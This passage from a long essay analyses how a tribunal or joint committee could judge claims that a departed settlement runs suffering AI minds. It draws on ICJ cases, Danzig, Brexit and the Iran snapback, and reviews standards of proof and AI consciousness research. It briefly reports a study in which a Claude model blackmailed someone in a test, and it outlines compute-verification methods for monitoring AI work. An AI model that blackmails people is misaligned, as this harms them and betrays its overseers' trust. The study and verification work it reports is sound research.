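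In Helfer and Slaughter's own theory, a government can make its promises more believable by letting a judge it doesn't control decide whether it has kept them. People are then more likely to notice a breach and call it one, which damages the government's reputation and helps its critics at home. A judge who gives way under pressure adds much less to the government's credibility. They propose "constrained independence", in which states keep courts in check through appointments, the courts' written powers and the opinion of other lawyers. They accept that dependent tribunals can suit disputes between two states, but think independent ones suit treaties among many states, such as those that protect a common resource or give rights to private people.

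Posner and Yoo's theory may not fit the settlement's case, even though the case looks like a dispute between two parties, which seems to favour their view. The theory needs both parties to be able to refuse a judge. Posner and Yoo argue that arbitrators who side with the stronger state would get no more work, because weaker states would reject them, but the settlers may be unable to reject anyone. The enforcer would also appear in every case, and a given settlement perhaps in only one, so an arbitrator who wanted more work would have far more reason to please the enforcer.

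Posner and Yoo also fault judges for weighing the interests of anyone outside the dispute. That is reasonable in a border dispute, but the exit condition exists to protect the minds in the data centre, who aren't parties to the case. A judge looking for a result that both the order and the settlers would accept might sacrifice those minds' interests. Helfer and Slaughter's comparison with treaties that give rights to private people fits much better.

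Posner and Yoo's argument about enforcement is stronger. National courts can be independent, they argue, because an executive carries out their judgments and a legislature can correct their mistakes. The order's executive would also be the accuser. It could impose a ruling against the settlers within minutes, but would obey a ruling against itself only if it chose to. Posner and Yoo conclude from Chad Bown's study of trade disputes that compliance depends more on the injured state's capacity to retaliate than on the tribunal's design. The settlers would have almost no such capacity. In the Rio Grande case, the arbitrators divided the disputed land in 1911, but the United States, much the stronger party, refused to accept the award. The two countries did not settle the matter until they agreed a treaty in 1963.

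### Ukraine asks a court to clear its name

Ukraine has asked an independent court to declare an accusation false, which is roughly what the settlers might want to do. Russia had accused Ukraine since 2014 of committing genocide in the Donbas, the eastern region that includes Donetsk and Luhansk, and gave this as a justification for its invasion on 24 February 2022. Two days later Ukraine applied to the ICJ. The Court had no general authority over the war, but both countries belonged to the Genocide Convention, a 1948 treaty that lets members bring disputes about the treaty to the Court.

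Ukraine wanted a ruling that there was no credible evidence that it had committed genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk. It also wanted a ruling that Russia had violated the Convention by using a false charge of genocide to justify invading Ukraine and recognising the two regions as independent states.

Russia did not attend the judges' hearing on interim measures in early March. On 16 March 2022, 18 days after the application, the judges ordered Russia by 13 votes to 2 to suspend its military operations. They said they had seen no evidence to support the allegation of genocide, and doubted that the Convention allowed a state to use force on another's territory to stop genocide. Russia rejected the order the next day and continued the war.

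Nearly two years later, on 2 February 2024, the Court allowed only part of the case to proceed. The barrister Drummond (2024), in *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, describes the judgment as a serious disappointment for Ukraine. By 13 votes to 3, the judges agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide. Russia had objected that a state can't ask a court to declare it innocent. The judges allowed the request in these circumstances because Ukraine made it during an armed conflict and Russia had allegedly acted on the accusation.

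By 12 votes to 4, however, they refused to rule on Russia's conduct. The majority reasoned that even if Russia had lied about a genocide and used the lie to justify invading, it would not have broken the Convention's duties to prevent and punish genocide. It might have broken the general rules on the use of force, but those rules aren't in the Convention, which was the Court's only source of authority in the case. As Drummond points out, this left Ukraine, which had brought the case, as the only party having to defend itself. The most it could win was a declaration of innocence, with no ruling against Russia and no compensation.

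In November 2024 Russia filed eight counter-claims accusing Ukraine of committing and inciting genocide, among other breaches, and asked for reparations. The International Court of Justice (2025) gave Ukraine until 20 May and Russia until 22 September to argue whether the counter-claims belonged in the case. On 5 December 2025 the court admitted them by 11 votes to 4, on the grounds that they concerned the same region, period, conduct and treaty as Ukraine's request.

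Lawyers disagree about who gained. Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, object that Russia can now seek findings of responsibility against Ukraine while Ukraine can't add matching claims against Russia. They work on legal cases arising from the invasion, so they aren't neutral, but some of the dissenting judges shared their concern. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic and its partners call the episode an example of how legal procedure can punish a victim. Foysal, in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, thinks Russia may regret its success, because it must now prove genocide and will discredit its own excuse for the war if it fails.

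### Fast orders and slow judgments

Ukraine's next written argument is due on 7 December 2026 and Russia's on 7 December 2027, according to *Genocide case*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. Hearings will follow, so a judgment before 2028 is very unlikely. By then, at least six years will have passed since Russia acted on the accusation.

This isn't unusually slow. The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar in November 2019 over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya minority, and the same court gave its judgment seven years later. It found by 9 votes to 6 that Myanmar had committed genocide, but it has not yet set reparations, according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026). AI judges could read the files much faster, but reading probably accounts for little of the delay in Ukraine's case. The parties spent most of a year arguing about whether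 counter-claims were allowed, and then each got a year for their next submissions. An exit agreement would need to set short deadlines, whoever the judges were.

The interim order is a better model. A court that can act in 18 days could tell the settlers to pause the suspect programs and tell the enforcer to take no further action while the case continues. It is important that the order bind both sides, because one that bound only the settlers would give the enforcer much of what it wanted before anyone had proved anything.

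The 2024 judgment also shows what can go wrong when a court, like the ICJ in that case, can rule on an accusation but not on the response to it. There are good reasons to decide the two separately, since proof that the settlers broke a condition doesn't prove that the enforcer may invade them. But if the settlers' agreement merely banned suffering minds and let a court hear disputes about the ban, they might end up like Ukraine, cleared after many years by judges with no power to condemn what the enforcer had done in the meantime. The agreement should make acting on a false accusation a breach and give the same court authority over it.

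None of this makes a party obey. Ukrinform reported that in November 2026 Ukraine's ambassador to the UN was still asking the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and the General Assembly to respond to Russia's refusal to carry out the Court's rulings. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the judgment against it unfair. The judgment is final, and Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that it cannot be appealed.

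A ruling can still help if somebody else acts on it. Thirty-two states joined the 2024 proceedings to support Ukraine's position, and a declaration that Ukraine was innocent could strengthen their case for helping it. The settlers would be much worse off than Ukraine, which has an army and powerful supporters and could keep fighting while it waited for a judgment. A settlement facing an overwhelming enforcer might no longer exist by the time it won.

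### A resident judge in Danzig

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, tried a quicker arrangement in Danzig, now the Polish city of Gdańsk. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles detached this mostly German port from Germany and made it a self-governing Free City. Poland conducted its foreign relations and had rights over its harbour and railways. Danzig was therefore something like a departed group, since it ran its own affairs under conditions that a larger neighbour was keen to enforce. The comparison is imperfect because most of the city's people had never wanted to leave Germany, and Poland was far from all-powerful.

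The League stationed a High Commissioner in Danzig. Under article 103 of the treaty, he ruled first on any dispute between the city and Poland about their agreements. Either side could appeal to the League's Council, which could ask the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the ICJ, for advice. Successive commissioners issued dozens of rulings, many on ordinary matters such as customs and railways.

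One dispute began in January 1925, when Poland put up its own letter boxes around the city. Danzig complained that the Polish postal service had no right to operate outside its building, and the commissioner ruled for Danzig in early February. Poland appealed, the Council consulted the Court, and in May the judges advised that Poland could collect and deliver mail throughout the port. By September the Council had approved a map showing where the port ended. Two rounds of judging and a survey took about eight months, less time than either party in Ukraine's case now has to write its next submission. The question was much easier than genocide, but a resident official also gave a first answer within weeks, and a wrong answer did little damage because the parties could appeal.

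League practice also discouraged either side from acting on its own while a dispute was pending. When Poland landed extra troops at its harbour depot in March 1933, the Council took this up within days and Poland withdrew them.

The system failed once Danzig's government, which it was meant to restrain, no longer needed it. The Nazi party won control of that government in 1933, and the city began settling its differences with Poland directly, which left the commissioner little to judge. He was still supposed to protect the city's constitution, but when Seán Lester, the Irish diplomat who held the post from 1934, protested as the Nazis suppressed their opponents, they boycotted him. He left for another League job in 1937. On 1 September 1939 Germany invaded Poland and annexed Danzig, and the local Nazi leader ordered the last commissioner, Carl Burckhardt, to leave.

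The commissioner depended throughout on the backing of governments. While he had it, he was inexpensive, quick and well informed about the city. A resident judge might serve the settlers equally well for routine complaints about inspections or missing records. But if they moved too far away for an appeal to be practical, they would have no equivalent of the Council to correct a bad first ruling.

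### Who could be neutral?

Nobody seems to have studied who could judge fairly when one AI enforcer is stronger than everyone else, so any answer is speculative. The experience of The Hague and Danzig helps only a little.

Other departed groups could serve as judges. They know what it is like to live under exit conditions, and they have an interest in seeing that everyone keeps them. The Gambia was able to sue Myanmar on a similar basis, as a fellow member of the Genocide Convention that had not itself suffered the harm. But these groups may fear that a conviction would set a precedent against them, especially if they run doubtful programs of their own. They may also fear the enforcer, which would push them towards convicting, and the two fears may not balance. Choosing judges by lot and keeping their votes secret would help, but an enforcer built to watch for violations might be able to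 discover how they voted.

**A separately built AI** would have no career to protect and no home settlement to worry about, and it could travel with a group to another galaxy. Its neutrality would depend on who built it, who could alter it and whose machines it ran on. Even an honest builder might train it on much the same material as the enforcer, so it could share the enforcer's mistakes about which programs suffer. It would also need the power to inspect the data centre, because otherwise it would have to rely on the enforcer's summary.

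The order and the settlers could at least test such a judge before they parted. Each could invent cases with known answers, including some with forged records, and check whether the judge's errors favoured one side. This would be a fairly good test of how the judge handles evidence, but a poor test of whether it can recognise suffering, because nobody knows the correct answers to that question.

A mixed bench might combine several people from other departed groups, two or more AI systems from different builders, and one judge nominated by each side. The ICJ's use of judges nominated by the parties is a small precedent. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Allegations of Genocide Case and Russia's Judge Ad Hoc* records that 13 regular members and two nominees, one chosen by each country, ruled on Russia's counter-claims. Ukraine's nominee, Yves Daudet, dissented. Nominees like him can make sure the other judges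 hear each side's best points in private deliberations, but they can't decide the case unless the rest are evenly split.

Mixing people and AI systems on the tribunal would help because they would probably fail for different reasons. The enforcer might frighten the human judges, and the AI judges might share a false theory of consciousness. A rule could therefore require a majority of each group to uphold a charge. That would protect the settlers against either failure alone, but it would also let either group block a true charge. If the human judges wrongly rejected one, the minds in the data centre would go on suffering even if every AI judge had voted to uphold it.

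## Can a joint body of both sides settle the matter?

The order and the settlers could also resolve the accusation themselves, in a committee where each side has an equal say and nothing passes unless both agree. Governments often do this. When Britain left the European Union (EU) in January 2020, they set up a Joint Committee to manage the terms of the exit. Under articles 164 to 166 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, Britain and the EU chair the committee together, and it meets whenever either of them asks. It decides only by mutual consent, and its decisions bind both sides as firmly as the agreement itself.

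A committee like this suits honest misunderstandings, which is probably how quite a few accusations would begin. For example, the enforcer might see thousands of programs reporting distress, while the settlers know that these are scripted patients used to train nurses. The settlers could bring the design records, the enforcer could explain what had alarmed it, and neither would have to admit to anything. The committee could also amend a badly worded condition, whereas a court could only interpret it. For four years after Britain's transition period ended, the Joint Committee could amend most parts of the agreement, but not its essential elements, to correct errors or deal with unforeseen situations.

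A joint committee works because both sides would rather have the right answer than a fight, but that may change when the charge is serious. If the settlers could lose their independence by being convicted, they will vote against conviction whether or not they are guilty, while an enforcer that believes its own evidence will vote for it. The committee then splits evenly, which is no evidence of who is right.

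### Who wins a deadlock?

The outcome then depends on what the agreement prescribes for a deadlock. Suppose the enforcer offers to drop the case if the settlers close one data centre, which would do them 10 units of harm. If nothing happens after a deadlock, the settlers can refuse without losing anything, even if they are guilty. If a deadlock automatically triggers sanctions that would do them 100 units of harm, they do better to accept, even if they are innocent, and the enforcer could have demanded nearly ten times as much. So although each side has half the votes, the accused effectively decides the case under the first rule and the accuser under the second.

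A third rule sends a deadlocked case to an outside tribunal. If the settlers expect the tribunal to convict them with probability *p*, and would lose 100 if convicted, they should accept any deal in which they lose less than 100*p* (ignoring legal costs and any dislike of risk). Guilty settlers facing good evidence might put *p* at 0.9 and concede a lot to avoid a hearing, while innocent settlers might put it at 0.05 and refuse to close the data centre. So a reasonably accurate tribunal improves the talks even in cases it never hears, but one that always convicts has the same effect as automatic sanctions.

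Real agreements and drafts have used all three rules.

### Britain's exit from the EU

Britain and the EU chose the third rule. Under Articles 167 to 181 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, they first hold talks in the Joint Committee. If they reach no solution within three months, either side can demand a panel of five arbitrators.

Most of the rules for choosing the panel are meant to stop either side from blocking its formation. Each side puts ten names on a standing list, and together they add five candidates for chair. When a dispute arises, each side picks two arbitrators, and those four choose a chair from the five joint candidates. If they can't agree within 15 days, either side can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to draw the chair by lot. If there is still no panel after three months, the Secretary-General can appoint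 one, so a government can delay the case by staying away but can't stop it.

The panel tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by majority, normally within 12 months, or six if the case is urgent. Its ruling binds both sides. The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, which the panel sets if the two sides disagree. If the winner thinks the loser still hasn't complied, it has to go back to the panel instead of retaliating on its own. The panel can then order a payment.

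The winner can suspend some of its own obligations only if the loser fails to pay within a month or continues to disobey for six months. The suspension must be proportionate to the breach, and it can't affect the part of the agreement that protects British citizens living in the EU and EU citizens living in Britain. The loser has ten days to object that the suspension is excessive, and an objection puts the suspension on hold until the panel rules. If every step took as long as it could and the loser refused to pay, the winner would wait nearly 20 months, plus the time allowed for compliance, before suspending anything.

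That pace is tolerable in a dispute over customs forms but would be far too slow for minds that really were suffering, unless the panel could first issue an interim order to pause the programs. The sequence is still a good model, because the accuser needs a ruling before it can respond, and the accused can challenge the size of the response before it takes effect.

### A court that belongs to one side

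The settlers would probably object most to something like article 174. Under it, the panel must refer any question about the meaning of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the court's answer binds the panel. That court has one judge from each member state, so Britain lost its judge by leaving. The court also decides whether Britain has complied with some of its earlier judgments, which comes close to ruling on the breach itself.

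The EU had a respectable reason for insisting on this. Parts of the agreement borrow concepts from EU law, and if a panel could interpret them independently, the same words might require different things in Dublin and Belfast. The court's role is also limited, because the panel decides whether a question of EU law has come up and must give its reasons. The panel also finds the facts and decides on any payment. The court is independent of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has often ruled against it.

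In the settlers' case, this compromise could let the order decide almost everything. Suppose their exit condition bans "suffering minds, as the order's law defines them". A neutral panel could accept everything the settlers say about what their programs do and still have to convict them, because the order's court had decided that such programs suffer. The order could also widen the definition after the settlers had left. If the enforcer interprets the order's law, as it might in an AI-run order, the accuser would decide the main question in the case.

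It would be safer to write the definition into the exit agreement and let only the joint committee change it. But either side could then block a change that new science had made necessary. For example, the settlers might veto a better test for suffering because their programs would fail it. The agreement therefore needs a separate way to break deadlocks over the definition, perhaps a scientific panel that the two sides choose in the same way as the arbitrators.

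The equal right to suspend obligations would also help the settlers less than it helps Britain, which has a large economy, because the settlers have little to retaliate with.

### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came close to the automatic rule. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN lifted sanctions in return. Like a departed group, Iran was under conditions that stronger parties wanted to enforce. The analogy is loose, because Iran had not left anything and had powerful friends.

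Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes a two-stage procedure. A participant that suspected "significant non-performance" could complain to a Joint Commission of everyone in the deal, which had up to 35 days to resolve the matter. If the Commission failed, the complainant could notify the UN Security Council. The old sanctions then "snapped back" into force unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

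This reversed the effect of the veto. A permanent member of the Council can normally block sanctions against a friend. Here the vote was on continuing sanctions relief, so Britain or France could block the relief, and Russia and China had no sanctions resolution to veto. FDD (2020), an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, pointed out that the UN resolution never defined "significant non-performance" and let the accuser judge whether it had occurred.

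Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day clock on 28 August 2025. They had strong evidence, since international inspectors had found Iran enriching uranium to up to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and holding nearly 50 times the stockpile the deal allowed, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). The resolution to continue the sanctions relief got 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed 9 votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

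Iran, Russia and China called the whole procedure void, arguing in part that the accusers had skipped the joint stage. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Russia accepted that the old sanctions return if the vote fails, but insisted that the process must begin with a referral under the deal. The three European governments replied that they had made that referral in January 2020. Russia answered that the Joint Commission had never decided to open the dispute process, and Iran said the process had never been completed.

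The underlying dispute was about the deadlock rule. If the Joint Commission had to agree before a case could begin, Iran or Russia could have blocked it indefinitely, and the automatic stage would never have begun. The joint stage gave Iran very little protection if a complaint from one side was enough. The settlers' agreement should specify exactly what starts and ends the joint stage, because otherwise either side could deny that the procedure ever happened.

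Iran and Russia also argued that the Europeans had broken their own promises under the deal and so had lost the right to accuse anyone. China blamed the United States, which had abandoned the deal in 2018, for leaving Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance. The same problem had come up in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger the snapback itself. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it claimed that the resolution gave it a fixed right to do so even though it had left the deal. Most of the Council rejected that claim. The three European countries had a stronger claim because they were still participants. But the procedure imposed a penalty without requiring anyone to decide whether Iran deserved it, and no judge ever ruled on whether an earlier breach by the other side excused Iran's.

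### Sanctions that half the judges reject

More than a year later, the two sides still disagree about whether the sanctions exist. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports Russia's position that the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025 and took the subject off the Council's agenda. France says the snapback had restored the older resolutions three weeks earlier.

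The snapback also restored a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The quarrel has spread to other Council business, and in August the Council still hadn't agreed who would lead its committees for 2026 (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

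The drafters kept deadlock from blocking the decision to impose sanctions, but it returned when the sanctions had to be carried out. This has probably weakened the penalty and may also have made it harder to lift. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026) explains that any economic relief for Iran has to pass through the same divided Council. An accused party has less reason to comply if nobody can promise that complying will end the penalty.

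A rule like this would leave the settlers worse off than Iran. UN sanctions depend on governments to apply them, and two of the most powerful refuse. An AI enforcer could carry out an automatic penalty by itself, so no one could weaken the penalty by refusing to apply it. The settlers should accept no less than the snapback gave Iran, which was at least 30 days' warning and a public vote.

### A council of two

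A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, uses the opposite rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council that would at first consist of only the United States and China. The council could act only by consensus, so either country could block a measure.

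Under the draft treaty, any member country could raise a concern about another, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, allows 10 days for the explanation. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the complainant could ask the Council to rule and request an inspection of the suspect site. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's ruling, so only the opening exchange is certain to be fast.

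Suppose China accuses the United States of secretly training a forbidden system. An inspection needs the Council's consensus, and a finding of violation presumably does too. The United States could block both, because the articles on the Council, inspections and disputes don't require an accused member to step aside. A smaller country facing the same accusation would have no vote, and the two big powers could together find it in violation. The draft therefore works as a joint body for its two strongest members and as an outside court for everyone else, and the settlers would be much more like the smaller country.

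Scher and colleagues would probably reply that neither power would sign a treaty under which the other could convict it, and they are likely right. Their draft also relies less on the Council than it first appears to. The United States and China would each keep watching for violations with their own intelligence services, and the coalition's technical body would have to share all its information with both. If the Council deadlocked over credible evidence, a country could still take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include the use of force, and the Council would review them afterwards. The draft sets short deadlines partly in the hope that countries will wait for a ruling before acting. But in a dispute between the two powers, the accused could block a ruling against itself, and the accuser could then use force and presumably block any finding that it was wrong to do so.

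The draft's rules on training AI systems contain a better idea. Medium-sized training runs need written approval in advance from both American and Chinese inspectors, so if they disagree, the run doesn't start. Equal votes, which protect the accused after a violation, protect the worried party when approval is needed in advance. The order and the settlers could use this rule for the most doubtful programs, with both sides approving a new kind of mind before anyone runs it. The drawback is that the order could then veto harmless projects, and settlers who needed permission for everything they built would have little independence.

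### Talks first, then a tribunal

The EU-UK procedure has the best deadlock rule of the three, because neither side gains much by refusing to agree. A version for the settlers could start with a joint committee and a deadline of perhaps two weeks, which the two sides could extend only by agreement. If the committee hadn't settled the case by the deadline, the case would go to a tribunal such as the mixed bench of people and AI systems. The order and the settlers would have agreed on a list of possible judges before they parted, and they would draw lots if they disagreed over the chair. Drawing lots is particularly useful here because there might be no outsider whom both sides trust to choose.

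Even two weeks could be far too long for programs that run much faster than human brains. Another part of Scher and colleagues' draft suggests a partial answer. It lets the head of the technical body tighten certain limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The enforcer could likewise pause the programs immediately, and the pause would end after a fixed time unless the tribunal extended it. If the tribunal deadlocked, the pause would still stop the possible suffering for a while, but the enforcer could not make it permanent. The enforcer could still abuse this power by ordering one pause after another, so each new pause on the same grounds should need the tribunal's permission in advance.

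The committee might also agree too easily. The order could drop a true charge in return for cheap energy, or the settlers could admit to a false one to get their trade back. Either bargain could sacrifice the interests of the minds in the data centre, who have no seat on the committee. One safeguard would be to publish every settlement and let an independent advocate for those minds take it to the tribunal. That would make some compromises harder to reach, and the advocate would have to represent minds that may not exist.

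## How sure must the judge be, and who has to prove what?

The settlement's case will probably begin with an alarm from the enforcer's monitoring. Even if the detector is accurate, its alarm often falls well short of proving the charge, because the chance that the alarm is right also depends on how common cheating is among departed groups.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 departed groups (2%) secretly run suffering minds. The enforcer's test catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent, so it flags 19 cheats and 49 of the 980 innocent groups. Only 19 of the 68 flagged groups (28%) are guilty. A judge who convicted all 68 would be wrong nearly three times out of four, even though the test gives the right answer for 95% of groups.

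Nobody knows what share of groups cheat, and the chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on that share. If 20% of groups cheated, the same alarm would be right 83% of the time. An enforcer that expects departed groups to cheat will therefore find its alarms convincing, so the settlers should be able to challenge that expectation as well as the test. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If the enforcer tested an innocent group once a year for 20 years, and the errors were independent, the group would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

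A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, it would flag about 18 of the 19 remaining cheats but only two or three of the 49 innocent groups, so a group that failed both tests would have an 88% chance of being guilty. But if both tests relied on the same mistaken theory of suffering, the second might flag all 19 cheats and 40 of the 49 innocent groups again, which would raise the probability of guilt only from 28% to 32%. Asking a second copy of the enforcer would be much like checking a doubtful newspaper story by buying another copy of the same paper, an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) recall in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*.

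### A different standard for each remedy

A 28% chance of guilt may justify one response and come nowhere near justifying another. Let *p* be the probability that the group is guilty, *W* the harm of acting wrongly against an innocent group, and *M* the harm of a missed violation. If the judge acts, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*, because there is a mistake only if the group is innocent. If the judge does nothing, the expected harm is *pM*. Acting is therefore better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

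*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

The table below sets *M* at 20. The units are invented, and only the ratios matter.

| Remedy | Harm if the group is innocent (*W*) | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 5% |
| One-week pause of the programs | 5 | 20% |
| Closing a data centre | 20 | 50% |
| Forced reabsorption | 180 | 90% |

One alarm would be enough for an inspection and a short pause. Two independent alarms would justify closing the data centre, but would not be quite enough for forced reabsorption. So each remedy needs its own standard of proof. If the tribunal required 90% for everything, it would block the inspection that might produce better evidence, while requiring only 5% would let the enforcer take over settlements that were almost certainly innocent. International law already varies the standard. Foysal notes that a finding of genocide needs "fully conclusive"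 evidence, a higher standard than the "credible evidence" at issue in Ukraine's case against Russia.

The formula makes the accuser's task too easy in one respect, because it assumes that acting against a guilty group does no harm and prevents all of the suffering. Forced reabsorption would hurt many innocent settlers even if the charge were true. And if a pause had already stopped nine-tenths of the suffering, forced reabsorption could prevent only the remaining 2 units, so the bar would rise to 180/182, or about 99%.

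The estimate of *M* is a bigger worry. A judge who counted each of ten thousand identical programs as a separate victim would multiply *M* by ten thousand, and the threshold for forced reabsorption would fall to 0.09%. In this example 2% of groups cheat, which is already above that threshold, so the enforcer could reabsorb every departed group without testing any of them.

An accuser that chooses its own *M* can get almost any threshold it wants. The order and the settlers should therefore fix the standards in the exit agreement, including a minimum for forced reabsorption that no estimate of harm can lower. In a real emergency, with vast suffering but only fairly good evidence, the tribunal would then have to rely on pauses and closures. That limit seems acceptable because they also stop suffering.

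### What counts as evidence of suffering?

All these calculations assume somebody knows how often the test is wrong. To measure that, researchers would need programs they already knew to be suffering or not suffering, and they have none.

The best-known way to assess consciousness in AI is to examine how a system works. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness, which are based largely on research on humans. One is a workspace of limited capacity that makes information available to many specialised parts of the system. An assessor checks how closely the system matches each property, then considers how well the evidence supports each theory and how likely it is that the right computations are enough for consciousness. The more indicators a system has, the more likely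 it is to be conscious. None of the systems they examined in 2023 was a strong candidate, though they saw no obvious barrier to building one.

Inspectors would then at least know what to look for in the data centre. But the settlers' condition bans suffering, and a conscious program might never have an unpleasant experience. The result also depends heavily on which theory the judge accepts. Shiller and colleagues combined 206 indicators with 13 views of consciousness, and asked experts how likely various systems were to have each indicator. Starting from a probability of one in six, they estimated a 2% chance that language models from 2024 were conscious on some views and a 57% chance on another. The combined figure was 8%, compared with 47% for chickens and 85% for humans.

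Taken literally, that means a tribunal requiring 90% couldn't find that humans are conscious. Shiller and colleagues warn against taking the numbers literally, since they depend on a largely arbitrary starting point. The human score is low partly because some theories lack good indicators, and the model also ignores what people know from their own experience. The comparisons between systems are more useful than the percentages, but a tribunal would need percentages to apply a standard of proof.

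Asking the programs wouldn't settle the matter either. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes a "gaming problem" for tests of sentience, which he defines as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An AI system trained on huge amounts of human writing has learned what people find convincing when others talk about their feelings, so it can talk the same way whether or not it feels anything. He mentions robotic patients at Imperial College London that are programmed to make pained faces when trainee doctors press too hard, which might horrify a visitor. The settlers' scripted patients for nurses could be just as misleading. Birch thinks the problem doesn't arise for a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain, so signs of pain there should carry much more weight.

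McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, doubts that anyone can apply a threshold to the probability of consciousness, because the margin of error is too wide to tell which side a system falls on. He suggests asking instead whether a system has valenced states, which would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. Biologists can rule out colour experience in sharks without deciding whether sharks are conscious, because sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Likewise, inspectors who found no valenced states in the settlers' systems could clear the settlers without deciding whether those systems are conscious. McClelland would avoid creating AI with valenced states at all.

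His question is probably easier, but researchers can't yet answer it reliably. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies from 2026 that found something resembling valence in language models. In one, researchers at Anthropic identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotions. The main dimension along which those patterns differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

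Williams accepts that the models have internal states that vary in strength and respond predictably to events. But Williams argues that nobody has shown that these states function like pleasure and pain, which make a creature seek more of something or less of it. When the Anthropic researchers strengthened either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern, the model became less likely to blackmail someone in a test. The model also used the same patterns to represent its own character's emotions, the user's, and those of people in stories. So an inspector who found intense "sadness" in the nurses' training program might only have found the program's representation of a patient's sadness.

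### Punishing what nobody can establish

On this evidence, a tribunal couldn't be 90% sure that the settlers' programs suffer, except perhaps in the case of an exact copy of a tortured human brain. That rules out forced reabsorption on this charge. Lighter punishments would be hard to justify too, because the settlers may have had no way to find out whether they were complying.

This uncertainty can still justify precautions. Birch doubts that there will ever be a definitive test for sentience. Birch (2025), *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A system is a candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough about the system to design precautions. An investigation priority doesn't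 meet that standard but might after more research. Birch put large language models in this category in 2024. He would ask panels of citizens whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent.

*When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) ties specific duties to levels of evidence. At the lowest level of evidence for unpleasant states, developers should avoid triggering them needlessly. With stronger evidence, they should monitor the system's welfare and actively reduce such states. At the highest level, they need a strong justification for any use that harms the system.

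These duties rise with the evidence, much as the remedies in the table do, but they concern how people should treat their own systems. Penalising someone else for weighing the evidence differently goes further. A laboratory that wrongly treats a program as sentient wastes some resources, whereas a million people could lose their self-government if a tribunal makes the same mistake. Zuradzki, in a commentary on Birch's book, asks for a justification specific to each domain for the priority Birch gives to not overlooking sentience. That priority seems reasonable for a short pause, but much less so for a punishment.

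A tribunal could instead punish recklessness, as courts punish drunk drivers who hit nobody. The settlers would be at fault for ignoring a serious risk, whether or not the programs felt anything. But Birch points out that governments don't understand sentience well enough to set legal limits, as they do with driving.

The exit agreement could set its own limits, such as requiring the settlers to register large programs, keep records of what they run, get approval before building certain kinds of mind and let inspectors test a sample. The settlers would know what they had to do, and if a record was missing, a tribunal could establish that to almost any standard of proof.

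Rules like these would catch some harmless conduct and miss some suffering. Birch has the same trouble deciding what a ban on risky AI research should cover. A ban based on clear routes to sentience would miss language models, and one that included them would cover virtually the whole AI industry. Because the rules only roughly track suffering, the penalty should match the rule the settlers broke. If they lose a week of records, the tribunal could order more inspections, but it shouldn't punish them as though it had proved torture.

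### What inspectors can check

The records are useful only if inspectors can tell whether they are true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to check one another's AI work. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. A data centre could register every job it runs. Inspectors would then rerun some of the declared jobs in a facility both sides trust, and check whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden job.

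For example, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can account for 715,000, any hidden work used at most 5,000. That would be too little for a large secret training run, but it might be more than enough to run a suffering mind, since nobody knows how much computing one needs.

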